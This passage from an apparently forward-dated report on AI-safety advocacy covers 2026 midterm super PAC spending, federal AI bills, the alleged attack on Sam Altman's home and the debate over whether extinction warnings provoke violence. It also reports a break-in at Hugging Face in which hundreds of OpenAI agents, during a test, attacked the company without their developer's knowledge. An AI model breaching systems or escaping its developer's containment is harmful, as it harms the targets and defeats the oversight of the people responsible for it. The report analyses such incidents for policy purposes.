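3. Stopping alone might not even prevent extinction, because an uncontrollable system would be as dangerous if a Chinese company built it. The danger could grow if the new leader were less careful.
4. A treaty would help only if each side could detect cheating, and governments have strong reasons to cheat when the prize is this large.

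Advocates reply that they want an agreement between governments. MIRI's draft treaty would bind other countries as well as the United States, and Representative Greg Casar says that his bill with Sanders pushes for international agreements so that nobody builds AI too powerful to control (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). They also argue that a country gains no advantage from a system it cannot control, so China's leaders have the same reason to stop as America's. Training the most advanced models takes large data centres and specialised chips, which inspectors checking for cheating could find more easily than software.

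This answers Johnson only if the halt depends on other countries joining it. The Sanders–Casar bill would also pause advanced development in the United States immediately, so his objection still applies to that part. The reply about shared interests also works only on someone who already believes that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A listener who thinks American engineers will manage it sees a prize and not a common danger. Advocates therefore can't use the treaty to avoid the argument about loss of control. Speaking to a Republican staff member, one could say:

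> You're right that stopping alone could give China the lead. We want a halt that binds both countries and that each can verify. We can't promise that Beijing would agree, but China's leaders would lose everything too if nobody can control a superintelligence. In the meantime, we could test our own models and report incidents without giving up our lead.

Thune thought Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead.

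### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its co-founder Brad Carson also helped found Public First Action, an advocacy group backed by Anthropic. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The figures for donations and spending on Alex Bores come from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

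| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Donors include | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

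An independent tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs, in races for 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' totals probably include spending the tracker left out, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future made him its first target. According to Weigel, the attack helped him at first by drawing attention to a candidate who was far behind. He finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network defeated Bores without electing someone who disagreed with him. The network also lost a planned donation, since OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, decided not to give another $25 million.

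Leading the Future won a much larger share of its races, mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, but it did badly in close ones. It and a related committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a state that Trump had carried by 18. The network also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina.

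Public First could celebrate House wins by Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado. But it lost its most expensive race, and Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races were defeated. In one Florida district, Public First spent $857,426 on a Republican who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. These results leave a safety movement that wants allies in both parties with more among Democrats than Republicans.

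Candidates did not always agree with the donors who supported them, either. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, later backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, one from each party, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

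Most advocacy groups should stay out of such contests. US law bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates, and groups that can legally take sides risk making an enemy of the winner.

### Whether AI moved votes

Before election day, safety groups said that AI would decide votes, while industry groups accused them of preparing to take credit for other people's victories. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) calls AI a "newly prominent issue" that stood out among many factors. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because WilmerHale is describing what candidates campaigned about, not why people voted as they did.

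Other evidence depends heavily on how the question is asked. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, whereas fewer than 0.5% named them unprompted in October. A voter can call AI a major factor when asked about it and still have chosen a candidate because of food prices. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI was part of wider anger about the economy, corruption and the influence of the rich. This is plausible, but it makes AI's own effect even harder to isolate.

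The ballot measures are clearer because people voted directly on the subject. Voters chose to restrict data centres in 40 of 41 measures, although 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio. None of this shows that voters acted on a fear of extinction. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, mentioned that risk in his victory speech, but he was probably going to win anyway. To measure AI's effect, researchers could compare Democrats who campaigned on it with similar Democrats who did not, in districts with similar voting histories.

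Hashim and WilmerHale differ more clearly on future legislation. Hashim expects Congress to pass tough safety standards and mandatory testing in the first few months of 2027. WilmerHale predicts a wide range of federal bills, but expects states to remain the main source of law on subjects such as chatbots and deepfakes. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 campaign.

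### What reached the federal bills

The three main bills on frontier AI in late 2026, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, contain much of what the moderate safety groups requested. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which matches the declaration's demand for overseers who can prohibit a system. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the more radical groups' position because it would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow.

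None of the three would ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill would, and it would also push for international agreements. A resemblance between a bill and advocates' proposals doesn't prove that its sponsors took their ideas from advocates. The ideas could also have come from Anthropic, which had already named the regulators of aviation and medicines as models and promised to put outside evaluators in its own laboratory.

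Any bill will also need Republican votes. If Democrats have 56 senators, as Hashim thought possible, they will need four more votes to overcome a filibuster and eleven to override a Trump veto. According to an *Economist* article that the Hindustan Times republished, Carson argues that supporters of regulation may have to compromise on how easily the government could shut down a model, and on whether a bill should cover only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots.

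The second compromise would test the coalition, because safety advocates could trade away the unions' and parents' demands for Republican votes. Until now, the advocates have worried that their allies would push extinction off the agenda. One solution is to keep the subjects in separate bills. Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, has already put developers' liability in a separate draft. According to National Law Review, children's online safety and controls on chip exports have the best chance of passing, so the parents may get their law first. If safety groups want the parents' help with the next bill, they should lobby for the children's bill too, and say openly that it will not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

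## Responding when events overtake the message

An organisation cannot control the news it has to respond to. In April 2026 a man who feared human extinction allegedly firebombed the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In July OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Each time, safety advocates had to respond quickly, and many of the people listening had never heard of them.

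### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Nobody was hurt. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), Moreno-Gama was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document in which he wrote that he planned to kill Altman and warned of humanity's "impending extinction". Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) quotes another passage, in which he wrote that he must "lead by example" if he was going to advocate killing.

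He had spent time in the advocates' forums. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had also joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told firmly that it would. The television station KRDO reports that he had talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

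On 5 May Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and he also faces federal charges. In June police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On 8 July a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. His lawyer said that Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Anyone writing about the case should check what the court has done since, and call him the accused unless it has convicted him.

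### Who blamed whom

Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026)). Critics blamed the advocates despite such condemnations. Two days later, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite".

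Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". He said doomers have a dark view of humanity, but he also criticised people who promise everyone a life of leisure in a beachside home. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, reports that Lehane wanted the industry to explain AI's benefits better.

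Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* replied that the executives now calling for calm had themselves said AI could destroy the world. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't settle whether such warnings make violence more likely. If they do, the executives' warnings may have contributed too.

Some hostility to AI has nothing to do with extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's San Francisco home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". After the attack on Altman's home, Transformer found ordinary Instagram users cheering it while people in AI safety condemned it. Advocates should answer for their own message, but they need not accept responsibility for everyone who is angry at a technology company.

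### Whether the message invites violence

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* makes the accusation as an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Advocates say that AI may kill everyone.
2. The greater the harm, the more extreme the measures people may take to prevent it. Dossier attributes this principle to the utilitarian ethics it thinks most advocates hold.
3. Petitions and laws may fail to stop the companies.
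4. If they fail, advocates have no reason to rule out violence.

Dossier accepts that the advocates' condemnations sound sincere, but says that none of their leading figures has explained how they avoid the conclusion.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky rejects the argument that the risk from AI justifies violence, because he thinks violence would not prevent extinction. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it down, Google would replace him. If one AI company collapsed, others would buy its chips. He argues that a ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere, and only governments can achieve that. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the parent was.

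Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* pointed out that the attacker may have thought Altman was speeding up the race and that getting rid of him would delay it. The essay implies that the delay would be very short. Yudkowsky adds that movements that turn to violence lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, and then fail.

The evidence that violence always harms a cause is weaker than he suggests. According to one commenter's summary of a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments by Orazani and colleagues, reading about nonviolent protest increased support for the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading about violent protest reduced support by 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In the radical flank experiments by Simpson and colleagues, violence by one group made a separate, moderate group slightly more popular. The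 violence in those experiments was stone-throwing and property damage, and people would presumably judge attempted murder more harshly. Still, the research does not show that violence always harms a cause, so advocates also need a moral objection to it.

Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. He thinks advocates talk more about its futility because almost everyone already agrees that it is wrong. But a hostile listener who hears only that violence would fail may conclude that the speaker would approve of it if it worked. Advocates can prevent this by adding one sentence saying that violence would be wrong even if it succeeded.

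Even if the belief that AI could cause human extinction led some people to violence, that would not make the danger less real. An engineer who thinks a bridge will collapse should say so, even though someone who hears the warning might attack the builder.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence. This is plausible, but one case can't show how often it happens. Moreno-Gama's lawyer blames psychosis, and a forum about extinction may attract people who are already desperate. Attacks are so rare that researchers would struggle to measure the effect of any particular message.

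Advocates can still choose their words with this risk in mind. Wright (2026) argues in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that speakers are not morally responsible for acts they never meant to encourage, but that it is worth working out which words make such acts more likely. He suspects that Moreno-Gama may have been influenced as much by a sense that rich people were blocking regulation as by Yudkowsky's arguments.

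Mowshowitz wants advocates to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves. But he thinks that people who believe "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" should keep saying it, because it is a claim about cause and effect, not blame. Advocates lose very little by dropping "murderer". A developer who expects to succeed safely does not intend to kill anyone, so even MIRI's rule against euphemisms does not require the word.

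PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would still exist but would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is a reasonable argument for organising, though Moreno-Gama had access to such a community and allegedly attacked Altman's home anyway. Mowshowitz also objected to PauseAI's claim that the world needs a thriving pause movement to avoid situations like this. A hostile reader could take the claim to mean that more attacks will follow unless the movement gets its way. An organisation responding to an attack should therefore leave the case for its own importance until later.

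### Rules, moderation and reporting threats

PauseAI prohibits violence and law-breaking. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that her group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. But anyone can join a public server, so moderators have to watch for trouble there.

After the attack, PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban. Colleagues intervened when they realised investigators might need the messages. If they had been slower, critics could have accused PauseAI of destroying evidence. Other groups can avoid this risk by telling moderators to save a banned member's messages before deleting them.

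Stop AI had faced a harder case in November 2025, because it involved one of its founders. During a dispute, Sam Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence and allegedly assaulted another leader, Matthew Hall. On 21 November, members found Kirchner missing and his home unlocked. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes the group's public statement, which said that he might be a danger to himself or others but that the group knew of no specific threat. Stop AI also alerted security staff at the major AI companies. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI told employees to shelter in place. Stop AI says it removed him that year. In April, Goldman reported that he was still missing.

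Stop AI's warning gave its critics an example of what they feared, but it also gave potential victims a chance to protect themselves and made it harder to accuse the group of covering up for a founder. In the same statement, members told Kirchner that they cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from". Someone contemplating violence may be more likely to stop if he believes it is not too late.

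When Moreno-Gama asked about violence, Stop AI's moderators also gave him the right answer, and he left. Someone who asks that question may need a private conversation as well as a rule. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told the *Washington Post* that preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort". A group could name two people to follow up on worrying messages. It could also decide in advance which messages to report to the police.

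If a similar attack happened again, a group whose forum the suspect had used could say:

> Someone attacked an AI executive's home last night. This was wrong, and it would have been wrong even if it had slowed AI down. The suspect posted in our public forum but held no position with us. We have saved his messages for the police. We want laws that bind every company, and we will pursue them only by peaceful means. If you know of anyone planning violence, please call the police now.

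This answers the question about effective violence before a critic can ask it. It leaves out the danger of AI, which the group can return to later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

Before the break-in, advocates had mostly relied on forecasts and staged experiments. A sceptic could say that researchers had designed an experiment to produce an alarming result, but it was much harder to say that about an attack on a real company. When Engagious added the break-in to its script, focus groups found a warning of catastrophe more plausible, though the firm had changed other things too. Several weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, most participants had not heard of it, so a speaker should briefly describe an incident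 rather than assume the audience knows about it.

The break-in supports some of the advocates' claims much better than others.

| Claim | What the break-in shows |
|---|---|
| AI models can attack a company without their developer's knowledge | This happened |
| AI can do damage before its developer releases it | This happened, during a test |
| AI companies cannot reliably contain their models | One leading company failed to do so |
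| AI models want freedom or power | Very little, since an attack does not reveal a motive |
| People could permanently lose control of a superintelligence | Very little, since the models were far less capable |

Suppose an advocate tells a legislator that an AI "escaped and tried to take over". An opponent can reply, as LeCun did, that human error was to blame, and the legislator may then dismiss the incident altogether. If the advocate had said only that one of the world's leading AI companies lost track of its own test, LeCun's explanation would have helped the case for regulation, because companies' mistakes are a good reason to have somebody else check their precautions.

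Exaggeration also makes the next warning less credible. People who learn that an advocate exaggerated the Hugging Face story have less reason to believe that advocate about a worse incident, when being believed may matter more.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios, the post drew more than 110 million views within days. It became much more controversial when Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

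Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, soon called for urgent action. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) and the Hindustan Times describe their proposals.

- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation.
- Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted urgent talks with China on testing and safety rules.
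- Ruben Gallego, also a Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.
- Bernie Sanders invited senators to a private briefing and promised a bill to ban superintelligence.

Ted Cruz, a Republican who has often opposed AI regulation, said on television, "This is scary stuff." He also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

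House leaders were in less of a hurry. The House had only four more days in session before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a bill about data centres. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. A senior Democrat who asked Solender for anonymity thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But they supported a select committee, partly because it could learn about AI so that other members' staff would not have to. A warning can therefore help produce action even from a lawmaker who doesn't believe it.

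The companies responded too. The Indian Express reports that Altman told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down, and that Anthropic wanted to work with other companies on the pace of releases. Within a week the heads of both companies had publicly called for a slowdown. OpenAI was already asking for mandatory national safety requirements. Lehane, who in April had complained about irresponsible talk, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." Advocates were competing with better-funded organisations to tell Congress what to do about the warning.

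### Groundwork or events

One explanation for the response Coxon set off is that advocates had spent years preparing Congress and the public for it. In April, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described their efforts to persuade the public that superintelligence could end human civilisation. Ladish, for example, had appeared in a viral video with Sanders, the senator who organised the September briefing. ControlAI had been briefing members of Congress and their staff since 2025.

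Much of what lawmakers proposed in September predated Coxon's post. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced their "kill switch" bill in July. That month six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was already working on a bill about catastrophic risks. Lieu and another Democrat had discussed a select committee with their party's leader the week before Coxon resigned. Congress was therefore already acting, but not necessarily because of advocates. The Hugging Face break-in might have prompted it to act, and Lieu had long argued for AI regulation.

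The other explanation is that people listened because an insider spoke soon after a frightening incident. Groundwork alone can't easily explain why so many lawmakers spoke up in the same week. Coxon could describe what AI researchers say in private, and he gave up shares in Anthropic to do it. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time.

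For a rough comparison, Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February, before the break-in, drew far fewer views than Coxon's. But the two cases also differed in other ways. Sharma's letter, which Morgan quotes, warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not just AI. Coxon made a simpler and more shocking claim, and Hubinger quickly backed him up. By September AI models were also more capable and the midterm elections were much closer.

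ControlAI's records could help separate the two explanations. A researcher could compare members of Congress whom ControlAI briefed shortly before 8 September with members who were still waiting for a meeting they had accepted. Both groups were interested enough to say yes. If the members who had already been briefed were much more likely to call for action that week, groundwork probably mattered. If there was no difference, those briefings probably did little, though years of wider publicity might still have influenced both groups. There may have been too few meetings in those weeks for a firm answer.

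A larger experiment could test whether explaining loss of control in advance makes an insider's testimony more persuasive. Researchers would randomly assign half of the participants to read an explanation. A month later, a random half of each group would read an insider's resignation letter, and the rest would read an unrelated text. Suppose the letter raised support for mandatory testing by 4 percentage points among people who had not read the explanation and by 10 points among those who had. The explanation would then have added 6 points to the letter's effect. Giving a random half of all participants an account of the Hugging Face break-in would show whether a real incident has a similar effect.

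The evidence so far suggests that Coxon and Hubinger largely determined the timing of the response. Earlier work by lawmakers, their staff and probably advocates seems to have determined much of its content, since lawmakers could not have drafted a bill overnight after Coxon's post.

The political effects outlasted the news coverage, but they were limited. In early December Congress was still considering several proposals to restrict advanced AI but had passed none, and in October hardly any voters had named AI as their top issue. The calls for a slowdown had not visibly slowed AI progress either, and in November the *AI 2027* forecasters thought it had sped up.

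### A procedure for the next event

A communications team can prepare most of its response before anything happens.

1. Verify the facts. Find the first-hand source for each claim and note what remains unconfirmed. Solender reports that Coxon spent four months at Anthropic, whereas Stauffer reported six weeks. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* complained that news coverage left out how briefly he had worked there, so an advocate who gets this wrong will hear about it. Critics make such mistakes too. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, police arrested two people over a shooting nearby, and Dossier presented it as a second attack on him. According to a report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said that there was no indication anyone had targeted his home.

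2. Say what the event shows and what it does not. Put both in the same short statement, so that a journalist is less likely to quote one without the other. If the event counts against the organisation's message, say that too. A team that has a statement ready for a frightening incident should also have one for a forecast that fails or a safety measure that works better than expected.

3. Have a request ready. ControlAI had already drafted its British bill to ban superintelligence when Alex Sobel introduced it on the day Coxon resigned. No group could have prepared that in a day. The request also has to suit the calendar. A House with four days left in session could not have passed a major AI law, but its members could have sponsored a bill or asked for a hearing.

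4. Correct errors publicly, in the place where people saw them. In his essay on violence, Yudkowsky said that critics had fabricated a quotation in which he proposed "nuking datacenters". A commenter then produced a real remark in which he had imagined the United States and China signing a treaty that involved nuclear weapons. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had already apologised for that remark. He could have avoided the exchange by mentioning the apology in the essay.

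In the week of Coxon's resignation, an organisation that wanted mandatory testing could have said:

> Jacob Coxon, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, says that people building AI fear it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some researchers still at Anthropic agree with him. Their fear doesn't show that they are right, and many other experts think they are wrong. We don't think the companies should settle that question by themselves. We are asking members of Congress to sponsor a bill requiring independent tests of the most powerful models.

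If the organisation had also published the wrong length of service, it could add a correction at the top of the same page:

> Correction: We originally said that Jacob Coxon worked at Anthropic for six weeks. Other reports say four months, and we have not confirmed either figure. We should have checked before publishing.
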